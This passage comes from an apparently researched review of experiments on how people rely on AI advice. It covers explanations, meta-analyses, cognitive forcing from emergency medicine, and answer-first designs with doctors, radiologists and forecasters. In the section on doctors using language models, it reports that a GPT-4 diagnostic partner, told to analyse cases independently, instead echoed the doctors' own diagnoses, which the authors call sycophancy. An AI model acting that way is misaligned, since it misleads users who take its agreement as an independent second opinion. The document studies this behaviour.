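| Explanation does not | 3 | 21 |

Two of the three exceptions are tasks used by Bansal and colleagues. In all three, people did just as well by this standard when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence figure, so the explanations may not have helped.

The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, after the results had been published. They counted written rationales as verifiable for questions about Wikipedia articles and as unverifiable for LSAT questions. That is reasonable, but someone who had seen only the interfaces might have classified them differently. Complementary performance is also harder to achieve than catching more mistakes, especially when the AI is very accurate.

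### Putting the evidence beside the explanation

An explanation can also help people verify an answer by pointing them to evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty. It was wrong on half the claims. Participants could open two source documents, and then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

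Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. The second also saw written reasons for the verdict, and the third saw written reasons for the AI's level of certainty. For the windmill claim, the reasons for the verdict quoted a document saying that a turbine on a good site could pay back its energy in three years or less. Readers could open the document and look for the quotation.

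| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in acceptance were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that written explanations increased or reduced overreliance. People who saw the explanations were less likely to open all the documents, and because the groups were formed at random, the explanations probably caused that drop. Some people may have found the quoted passages sufficient, which would save effort without necessarily making their decisions worse.

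Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and at the end they rated how much they trusted the AI. Those who relied more on the documents tended to trust it less (r = −.29), while those who relied more on its explanations tended to trust it more (r = .26). Both correlations are weak, with trust accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in what people relied on. They also don't establish cause, since reading the documents may have made people more sceptical, or sceptical people may have checked the documents more. One participant described the latter: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

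*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints this experiment as a thesis chapter and adds no new data. The ratings measure trust, not how often people accepted wrong advice. Across all participants, trust was positively correlated with acceptance of the AI's advice (r = .43), but Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups. This is hard to reconcile with the overall figure and may be an error.

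Easy access to the evidence seems to have made people check it more. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, where the sources were links to outside websites, people clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. The tasks also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

The experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance, because every group had them. People could also reject the AI's verdict by choosing "do more research", without finding the right answer, which made rejection easier than in most of these studies. The researchers chose this design because in early trial sessions, where people judged the claims themselves with no time limit, they often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

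### What pooled analyses find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare results across different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, a result of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison, between advice with and without an explanation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines more broadly whether people working with AI outperform whichever of the two does better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats that analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results.

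| Analysis | Comparison | Effects pooled | Average effect | Variation not due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against unexplained advice | 11 | 0.07 | 57% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no AI | 33 | 0.59 | 85% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 | 98% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | 94% |
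| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 93% |

Only the top row isolates the effect of adding an explanation, and the average effect there is close to zero. The last column gives the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce, which is substantial even in the top row. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another similar experiment could fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both real harm and real benefit.

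The larger effect in the second row shows that people do better with explained advice than with no advice, but most of that gain could come from the advice rather than the explanation. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence figure as an explanation, whereas Bansal and colleagues used it as their baseline. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues therefore contribute to the second row but not the first.

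A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 27 articles, compared with the nine that Schemmer and colleagues used. It compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants. Adding explanations improved task performance slightly on average, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

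In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people working with AI gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = .002). The 2026 result is exploratory, and the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to explanations. Even if explanations did produce the gain, they could have done so just by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are.

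These analyses pool overall performance, so they can't show whether explanations helped people catch mistakes. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they made people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found on beer reviews.

### How well verifiability explains the conflict

Results may vary between studies because explanations help most when they let people check the AI's answer. This theory fits several of the results. Highlighted paths helped people in hard mazes, while highlighted words helped no more than a confidence figure. In the experiment at MIT Solve, written rationales made people more likely to follow rejections based on opinion, but not those based on facts they could look up.

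It may also explain why Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, similar past cases and counterfactuals. The type of an explanation doesn't determine whether someone can use it to check an answer. For example, highlighted text can help someone check Einstein's birthplace but not the AI's answer about the film review. A better test would be to have people who don't know the results rate how easily each explanation lets a user check the answer, then see whether those ratings predict the explanation's effect.

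Other results fit the theory less well. On book reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighted words improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, although such highlights don't let a reader verify the answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explained and unexplained advice, the largest gain came from an experiment on type 1 diabetes, where the explanations were rules or examples. The largest loss came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), where the AI also explained its predictions with rules. Neither rules nor examples obviously prove an answer, so the theory would predict little effect from them. But the comparison includes only 11 results, so the largest gain and loss may be due largely to chance.

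Even when people can't use an explanation to verify the AI's answer, it can help by revealing that the AI's reasoning is badly flawed. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even though the patient may still have cancer. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a few studies have found this benefit when the errors were glaring, but they think such cases are rare because an AI is often wrong for a believable reason.

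The mazes are the opposite exception, because people could verify the answer but the explanation brought no clear benefit. A patient person could use the written directions to trace the path and find the wall, yet the directions didn't reduce overreliance. This is probably because tracing the path took effort, which Fok and Weld allow for by treating verifiability as a matter of degree. The result for the medium mazes is harder to explain, because the path was highlighted and easy to follow.

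An easily checked explanation doesn't help a person who accepts the AI's answer without looking at the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without checking it, whereas a good explanation makes the answer easier to check.

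## The experiment that brought cognitive forcing to AI advice

### A remedy for doctors' first impressions

Cognitive forcing began in emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments come from errors of thinking, many of which doctors can avoid. For example, a doctor who spots a broken bone in a hand X-ray may stop looking and miss a dislocated finger joint. Croskerry wanted doctors to watch their own thinking, recognise situations where such mistakes are likely, and have a way to prevent them, such as always looking for a second injury.

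Some strategies for countering bias apply to almost any case. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* suggests that doctors ask themselves what the second most likely diagnosis is, and which diagnosis they must not miss. Other strategies are rules for one common problem. For example, a hospital team might run the same three tests on every adult with chest pain whose condition is getting worse, whatever they think the cause is.

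A doctor has to remember to use a strategy like this, and may see no reason to when they feel sure of a diagnosis. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs (planned pauses before a decision) build the reminder into the work. In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues distinguish teaching, which aims to improve later decisions, from tools that doctors use while making a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues make the same distinction and use the term "cognitive forcing function" only for the tools.

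### What trials in medicine found

The best-known failure was an attempt to teach cognitive forcing to medical students. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 students a 90-minute seminar on two common biases and how to counter them. Another 46 students had the time free for private study. In an exam more than three weeks later, two cases had a second diagnosis to find, and 52% of the seminar students looked for it, compared with 48% of the others. On two cases where the obvious diagnosis was wrong, 45% of each group found the right one.

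The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers also assigned students by teaching rotation, not at random. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes at least one randomised trial in which teaching worked. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer of them when diagnosing bipolar disorder in children from written cases.

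Tools used during the diagnosis have a mixed record too. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, made doctors and medical students complete an on-screen checklist after each written case before they could go on to the next. The prompts, which spelled SLOW, asked, among other things, whether they were sure, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. People with the checklist got an average of 2.8 of the ten cases right, compared with 3.1 for people without it (p = .49). Both groups took about the same time, so some people may have clicked through the prompts without thinking. Three quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving far fewer people than planned. In separate interviews, doctors who tried the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and felt it made them more careful.

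In the University of Iowa's *Diagnostic Time-Out* trial, seven doctors examined real patients and then read aloud a list of possible causes for the main symptom, while seven others worked as usual. The doctors with the list considered 6.5 possible diagnoses per patient and misdiagnosed 11% of their patients, while the others considered 3.4 and misdiagnosed 18%. The trial had only 100 patients and 17 errors, so the difference in misdiagnosis rates could easily be chance (p = .46). Reading the list led a doctor to correct a diagnosis only once, when swollen legs that the doctor had blamed on kidney failure turned out to be a side effect of medication.

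Reconsidering a diagnosis can also make it worse. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked some students for their first impression of four written cases. Others had to list alternative diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, before giving a final answer. First impressions were right 47% of the time. Final answers after reflection were right 41% or 42% of the time, depending on how many alternatives the students had to list. The difference was not significant. Students who reflected listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but often didn't choose it. They changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 40 times, and from a wrong one to a right one 30 times.

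Reviews that combine many such studies are a little more encouraging. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, found six randomised trials, two of which reported a significant improvement. Studies more often reported fewer errors when the checklist told doctors to do something specific, such as measure particular intervals on a heart trace, than when it prompted them to think. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled experiments on tools for use at the moment of diagnosis and found a small average gain in accuracy (0.20 on the standardised scale, p < .001) after excluding three experiments that had trained people with the tool beforehand.

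Buçinca and colleagues read the medical research more favourably than this. They write that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than teaching does, and cite the trial by Sherbino and colleagues as part of the evidence. But that trial tested only teaching, so it shows that one seminar failed and offers no evidence about tools.

The medical results also don't apply directly to AI advice, because a doctor with a checklist has to doubt their own answer, while someone using an AI has to doubt the machine's. O'Sullivan and Schofield observed that people rarely changed their minds once they had answered, which may be one reason the checklist did so little. Someone using an AI can form a view before they see its answer, and the same stubbornness would then protect them against wrong advice but also make them slower to accept right advice.

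### Six versions of the meal task

Buçinca and colleagues used the meal task to compare three forcing designs with two simple explainable designs and with no AI at all.

| Design | What participants saw | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and two menus of ingredients | Baseline |
| Explanation | The recommendation and explanation straight away | Simple explainable AI |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus a confidence figure when the AI was unsure | Simple explainable AI |
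| On demand | A button to reveal the recommendation and explanation | People who ask for advice should pay more attention to it |
| Answer first | The recommendation and explanation after they had answered, with a chance to change the answer | People should want to know why the AI disagrees with them |
| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the recommendation and explanation after 30 seconds | People should form their own answer, then check whether the explanation supports it |

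None of the designs in the experiment asked participants to consider why the AI might be wrong, although summaries sometimes claim that they did. The answer-first design came closest, because the researchers hoped it would make people curious about a disagreement without being prompted. The paper may have added to the confusion by mentioning an example from medicine, where asking someone to rule out an alternative is an established forcing function. The experiment therefore offers no evidence about whether prompting people to criticise the AI's answer works.

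Each forcing design could also reduce overreliance without making anyone think harder about the explanation. In the on-demand design, a person who never pressed the button couldn't follow wrong advice, because they hadn't seen any. In the wait design, a person could spend the 30 seconds looking at something else. An answer-first design prevents anchoring on the AI's answer, but people may then favour evidence for the answer they already gave. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats this confirmation bias as a separate problem from anchoring. It suggests fairly simple remedies for anchoring, such as a delay before the final decision, and says confirmation bias often needs more demanding ones.

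The researchers recruited 260 American adults through Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus for the top scorer in each batch. They excluded 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had chosen to take out an ingredient that wasn't on the plate, and 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't report, which left 199 participants.

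Each person used two designs in turn, answering a practice question and 12 scored questions with each. The simulated AI was right on nine of the 12 and missed the main source of carbohydrates on the other three. People without AI answered the same questions.

### Choosing the right ingredient

The results are clearest for the first choice, which ingredient to remove, because the AI made its mistakes there. A random guess would be right about 10% of the time.

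| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, wrong-advice questions | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Both kinds of AI help raised overall accuracy by almost the same amount. The researchers had predicted that forcing would raise it more than simple explanations would, and it didn't, though only a quarter of the questions involved wrong advice.

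On questions where the AI gave wrong advice, forcing raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% (p = .003). The share who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed, so forcing did not simply lead people to replace the AI's mistake with their own.

Even so, people in the forcing designs accepted the wrong ingredient about half the time. They did much worse on these questions than people with no AI, who were right 49% of the time. People without AI did slightly better on these questions than on the whole set, so the questions weren't unusually difficult. Many participants, with or without a forcing step, must therefore have followed the AI's advice and made a mistake they would have avoided alone.

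The comparison with people working alone also makes it less clear how forcing helped. Buçinca and colleagues designed the forcing steps to make people examine each explanation, and they interpret the result as a sign that people did. But a person who ignored the AI would have had roughly an even chance of finding the right ingredient, so forcing would have produced the same kind of improvement if it led some people to keep their own answer without reading the explanation. The accuracy figures aren't enough to tell this apart from careful checking.

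The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, nor did the two simple designs. This is weak evidence that they work equally well. The paper's analysis of wrong advice covers 663 answers across the five AI designs, or about 44 people per design with three wrong recommendations each. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference, such as one between waiting and answering first. The main result is an average over the three forcing designs, so it does not show that any particular design reduces overreliance. The experiment also did not test whether people who answered first learned anything they could use later without the AI.

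### Choosing the whole swap

The results look weaker when participants had to get both choices right. The researchers ranked possible replacements by how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. They measured similarity in taste as the proportion of all the flavour molecules in either ingredient that were found in both. Only the top-ranked replacement for the right ingredient counted as correct. Few people could work that out from a photograph, and participants without AI got both choices right 17% of the time.

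People chose the best swap on 35% of all questions with simple explanations and 33% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised this rate from 3% to 9% (p = .003). People without AI scored 18%.

Overreliance on the whole swap was 30% with simple explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that was not significant. These figures are much lower than those for the ingredient alone because a person had to copy both of the AI's choices to count as overreliant. In the invented example from earlier, where the AI misses the rice, a person might follow the advice to remove the broccoli but pick a different replacement for it. The scoring for the whole swap counts that answer as the person's own error, even though the AI led them to remove the wrong ingredient. With simple explanations, roughly a third of all answers to questions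 where the AI's advice was wrong were of this kind.

The ingredient choice is therefore the better measure of whether people noticed the AI's error, and the paper's claim about overreliance depends on it. The abstract reports that forcing significantly reduced overreliance but does not mention that this held for one of the two choices and not for the complete decision.

Participants with AI help also fell well short of the AI's own 75% accuracy. They chose the right ingredient 56% or 57% of the time, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice as well as accepting wrong advice.

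### What participants thought of the designs

After each set of questions, participants rated four statements from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

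The only significant difference between forcing and simple explanations is in the last row, where people found the forcing designs more complex. Average trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but chance could explain both gaps. People did not find the task harder with forcing, although the designs were meant to make them think more. They clearly preferred either kind of AI help to none.

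These averages don't match the usual description of the experiment, that participants disliked the designs that helped them most. The abstract similarly says that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence for this comes mainly from correlations. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse. People who found the task more difficult tended to choose the right ingredient more often. The researchers had predicted a negative correlation between liking a design and doing well when the AI was wrong.

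This kind of correlation is weaker evidence of a trade-off than a difference between the designs would be. Whichever interface they use, people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it, so they will make more mistakes when it is wrong. They also have less work to do and may find the task easier. People who found the task difficult did worse when the AI was right, which would make sense if they relied on it less. The correlations could therefore come from differences between people, even if forcing had no effect on how much anyone liked the system.

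By contrast, the doctors who tried the SLOW checklist liked it, but it did not measurably improve accuracy in the trial. In both cases, users' opinions were a poor guide to whether the design helped them.

### People who enjoy thinking

The other evidence for a trade-off comes from comparing participants with higher and lower need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that forcing might mostly help people who were already doing well. They planned this comparison in advance and split participants at the median questionnaire score.

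Across the AI designs, the half with high need for cognition chose the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the other half. The table shows how forcing changed each group's ratings and their answers to questions where the AI's advice was wrong.

| | High: simple | High: forcing | Low: simple | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
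| Best whole swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

In the high group, every difference between simple explanations and forcing in this table is significant. These people, who enjoy thinking, performed better with forcing but trusted and liked it less and found it more complex. In the low group, the only significant difference is the improvement in choosing the right ingredient.

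The researchers conclude that forcing helped people with high need for cognition more, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and people with low need for cognition. The data support this less firmly than the wording suggests, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not establish that the groups differ, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference. The two groups improved by similar amounts on choosing the right ingredient, 21 and 17 percentage points, and overreliance fell by about a quarter of its starting level in both. The clearest sign of unequal benefit is in the results for the whole swap, where the high group gained nine points and the low group three.

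More surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking started with higher overreliance. With simple explanations, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The reverse should be true if people accept wrong advice mainly because they dislike mental effort. The others may have paid less attention to everything, including the AI. They chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people who enjoy thinking. People can't follow a recommendation they haven't read, so low overreliance isn't always a sign of careful checking.

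Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with low need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing, since they didn't seem to mind the versions in the experiment. But the experiment didn't test stricter versions, and people who barely noticed a mild forcing step might still object to a severe one.

### How far the result reaches

Participants earned a few dollars for making choices about photographs of food. The researchers picked this task because judges and doctors are expensive and hard to recruit, and most adults know something about nutrition. The stakes were low, so participants had little reason to worry about mistakes, and with only one bonus per batch, most had little hope of earning more by trying harder.

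Participants used each design for only a few minutes, which is too short to show whether they would rely on the AI less as they learned how often it failed, or whether the forcing step would become less effective as they got used to it. Someone who uses an answer-first system every day might start entering careless first answers just to see the advice.

The AI also made only one kind of mistake, which people could spot by looking carefully. Forcing people to slow down is most likely to help with mistakes like that. It would help less if they lacked the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

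The researchers acknowledge that using a single low-stakes task is a key limitation. They still have some confidence that the effect will generalise, because experts making serious decisions also take mental shortcuts. But the medical trials tested forcing on people trained to make such decisions, and most found no significant gain in accuracy.

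## Other forcing designs: order, partial explanations and prompted questions

The meal experiment did not show which of its three forcing designs reduced overreliance. Other studies, some with doctors as participants, have separately tested answering first and waiting. Other forcing designs take effect when the advice arrives or afterwards. One leaves out part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest, and another requires them to respond to a question about the AI's answer before they can go on.

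### Anchoring on the AI's answer, and clinging to one's own

People who see an answer before thinking about a question tend to start from that answer and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. For example, a radiologist who opens an X-ray that an AI has already labelled "enlarged heart" may look at the heart first and stop once it seems big enough. An answer-first design prevents this because the radiologist has to read the image before seeing the label.

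Once people have their own answer, though, they can be slow to change it when they later receive advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research on why. People don't like to waste effort they have already spent, they find it uncomfortable to contradict themselves, and they look for evidence that they were right. They also tend to regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when the reversal improved the result.

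This stubbornness can lose people more right answers than it gains them. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person can't tell which 70, and switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time. They get 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 right answers. If answering first makes them switch only 50% of the time, overreliance on these questions falls from 60% to 50%, but they get only 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 right answers.

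An answer-first design can therefore reduce both overreliance and accuracy. When the AI is right in most disagreements, the design improves accuracy only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

### Forecasting before seeing the algorithm's forecast

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested the answer-first design on forecasts. They gave Mechanical Turk workers short profiles of real people. In one version, 1,156 participants estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 estimated how likely a borrower was to default on a loan. Each participant made 40 predictions on a scale from 0% to 100%.

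Some participants saw only the profile, while others saw it alongside the algorithm's prediction. In the answer-first group, which Green and Chen call "Update", participants predicted from the profile alone, then saw the algorithm's prediction and predicted again.

Each prediction earned a score between 0 and 1 based on how close it was to the actual outcome. If a borrower repaid the loan, a prediction of 0% risk scored 1, a prediction of 50% scored 0.75 and a prediction of 100% scored 0. Participants' bonuses depended on these scores. The table shows the average scores.

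| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown straight away | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answer first: initial prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answer first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both versions, the answer-first group did best of the human groups, and significantly better than the group that saw the algorithm's prediction straight away (p = .041 for defendants and p = .019 for loans). The differences look tiny, partly because nobody can forecast these outcomes well. For defendants, seeing the prediction straight away closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, and answering first closed 60%.

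People in the answer-first group made their initial predictions (third row of the table) without seeing the algorithm's prediction for that case. These initial predictions were still clearly more accurate than those of people with no algorithm, and about as accurate as those of people who were shown the algorithm's prediction. Green and Chen think that seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases had trained the answer-first group. For defendants, the group's initial predictions improved over the 40 cases, and for loans they improved sharply after the first case. Much of the benefit of answering first may therefore have come from repeatedly comparing one's own estimate with a better one, rather than from avoiding an anchor.

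Results from another group in the experiment also suggest that anchoring did little harm. The researchers filled in the algorithm's prediction as this group's default answer, which is about as strong an anchor as an interface can provide. The group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who only saw the prediction. The algorithm predicted more accurately than the participants, so starting from its answer didn't hurt their accuracy.

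Answering first improved people's forecasts but didn't make them better at judging the algorithm. The experiment doesn't measure overreliance as most studies in this field do, because a forecast of 40% is neither right nor wrong. Green and Chen instead checked whether people gave the algorithm more weight on cases where its prediction turned out to be closer to the truth. People in the answer-first group did not, and those who happened to see the algorithm do better even tended to rate it as less accurate. Fok and Weld object that judging people case by case is harsh when the outcome depends partly on luck, but people rated the algorithm's accuracy across all 40 cases.

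It may also have made them fairer. The defendants' profiles included their race, which the algorithm didn't use. When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than unaided people usually did, participants who saw its prediction straight away gave it an average weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. A weight of 0 means ignoring the prediction, and 1 means adopting it. The gap was 0.38 in this group and 0.07 in the answer-first group.

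That comparison favours the answer-first design. For people who answered first, Green and Chen measured the algorithm's influence from each person's own initial prediction, but for everyone else they measured it from the average prediction of people without an algorithm. If someone's initial prediction was already too high for Black defendants, the measure would not count that error. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing final predictions with the algorithm's. People who saw the algorithm's prediction straight away deviated from it in a way that favoured white defendants by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for people who answered first. So the improvement seems to be real, even if the first measure exaggerates it.

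### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato had previously run a similar experiment on forecasts and found no anchoring and no difference in accuracy between the two orders. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI predicted whether each finding was present and gave a confidence figure. Some radiologists saw these predictions from the start, while the others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

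Much like the stubborn person in the example above, radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its verdicts from the start did only slightly better than those who answered first, because they also followed more of its mistakes.

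For each finding, the radiologists could say that they wanted a colleague's opinion. Answering first made them less likely to do so when they disagreed with the AI. This is worrying because disagreeing with a fairly accurate AI is a good reason to have someone else look, and it suggests that they had stopped treating the question as open. Those who answered first also rated the AI as less useful.

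The extra step didn't make the radiologists slower overall. Anchoring was also minimal for findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists checked these carefully regardless of the AI's output. If so, an answer-first rule may help least with the findings where mistakes are most dangerous, though 19 people are too few to settle that.

The cases were also unusual. The researchers deliberately chose many X-rays on which experts disagreed, and defined the right answer as the one given by at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists. On such images, some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so most decisions involved ruling a finding out.

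### Doctors working with language models

A language model can discuss a case instead of just labelling it, which gives a doctor more to react to in either order. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 set up as a diagnostic partner. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

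The 27 doctors in the AI-first group could use the model from the start. The other 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, which was supposed to give its own analysis, compare it with theirs and criticise both.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
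| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than doctors without the model. The difference between the two orders was not significant (p = .22), and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about two points in favour of answering first to eight in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = .026).

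Despite these results, anchoring may still be harmful. The model was so good at these cases that being drawn towards its answer usually helped. Everett and colleagues didn't report separately how doctors did when the model was wrong, which is when answering first should help. The groups also differed in more than order, because the model's comparison of the two analyses was a standard step for doctors who answered first and optional for the others.

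Doctors who answered first still sometimes changed their answers after consulting the model. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of roughly 146 cases and fell in 12. But the trial also found that the model anchored on the doctor's answer. Earlier experiments couldn't have had this problem because their AI never saw the person's answer.

The researchers told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but they found from comparing transcripts that it didn't. In 48% of a sample of answer-first cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the model had not seen a doctor's answers, its list fully overlapped with doctors' diagnoses for the same cases in only 3% of cases. The sample was small, with 29 cases from each group, but the gap is very large.

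Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which they attribute to training that rewards answers people like. In an answer-first design, the doctor commits to an answer in order to compare it with a second opinion, and sycophancy defeats this purpose by making the second opinion partly a copy of the first. A doctor who doesn't know this may take the agreement as confirmation, as people did in the used-car experiment when two verdicts from the same model matched. One remedy is to have the AI generate its answer before it receives the doctor's.

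In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, difficult cases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. One group worked alone. The other answered first, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 that had been fixed in advance, and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among those given. People working alone were right 37% of the time, people with the AI 58%, and GPT-5 alone 77%.

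Doctors in the trial often failed to use correct advice after giving their own answer first. GPT-5's suggestion was correct in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left the other 93 (52%) wrong. They may have been reluctant to give up their answers, or they may not have found the correct suggestion convincing. No group saw the AI's suggestion first, so the trial couldn't measure how much of this was due to the order.

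In the other direction, only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This figure probably understates overreliance. The 69 seem to be all the right first answers in the group, including those where GPT-5 was also right and couldn't have misled anyone. The figure also leaves out doctors who switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer suggested by the AI.

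Before seeing any suggestions, doctors in the AI group gave correct first answers only 25% of the time, compared with 37% for doctors working alone on the same kind of cases. The gap could be due to chance differences between the groups, or people could put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. If the second explanation is right, answer-first designs would get less of the independent thought they are meant to encourage. Green and Chen found the opposite pattern, but their participants were paid for accurate predictions, while these doctors were unpaid volunteers.

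### Making people wait

A delay gives people time to think without requiring them to write anything down. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) tested this in online and in-person experiments where people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help. The speed of the advice varied between groups. When the advice came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

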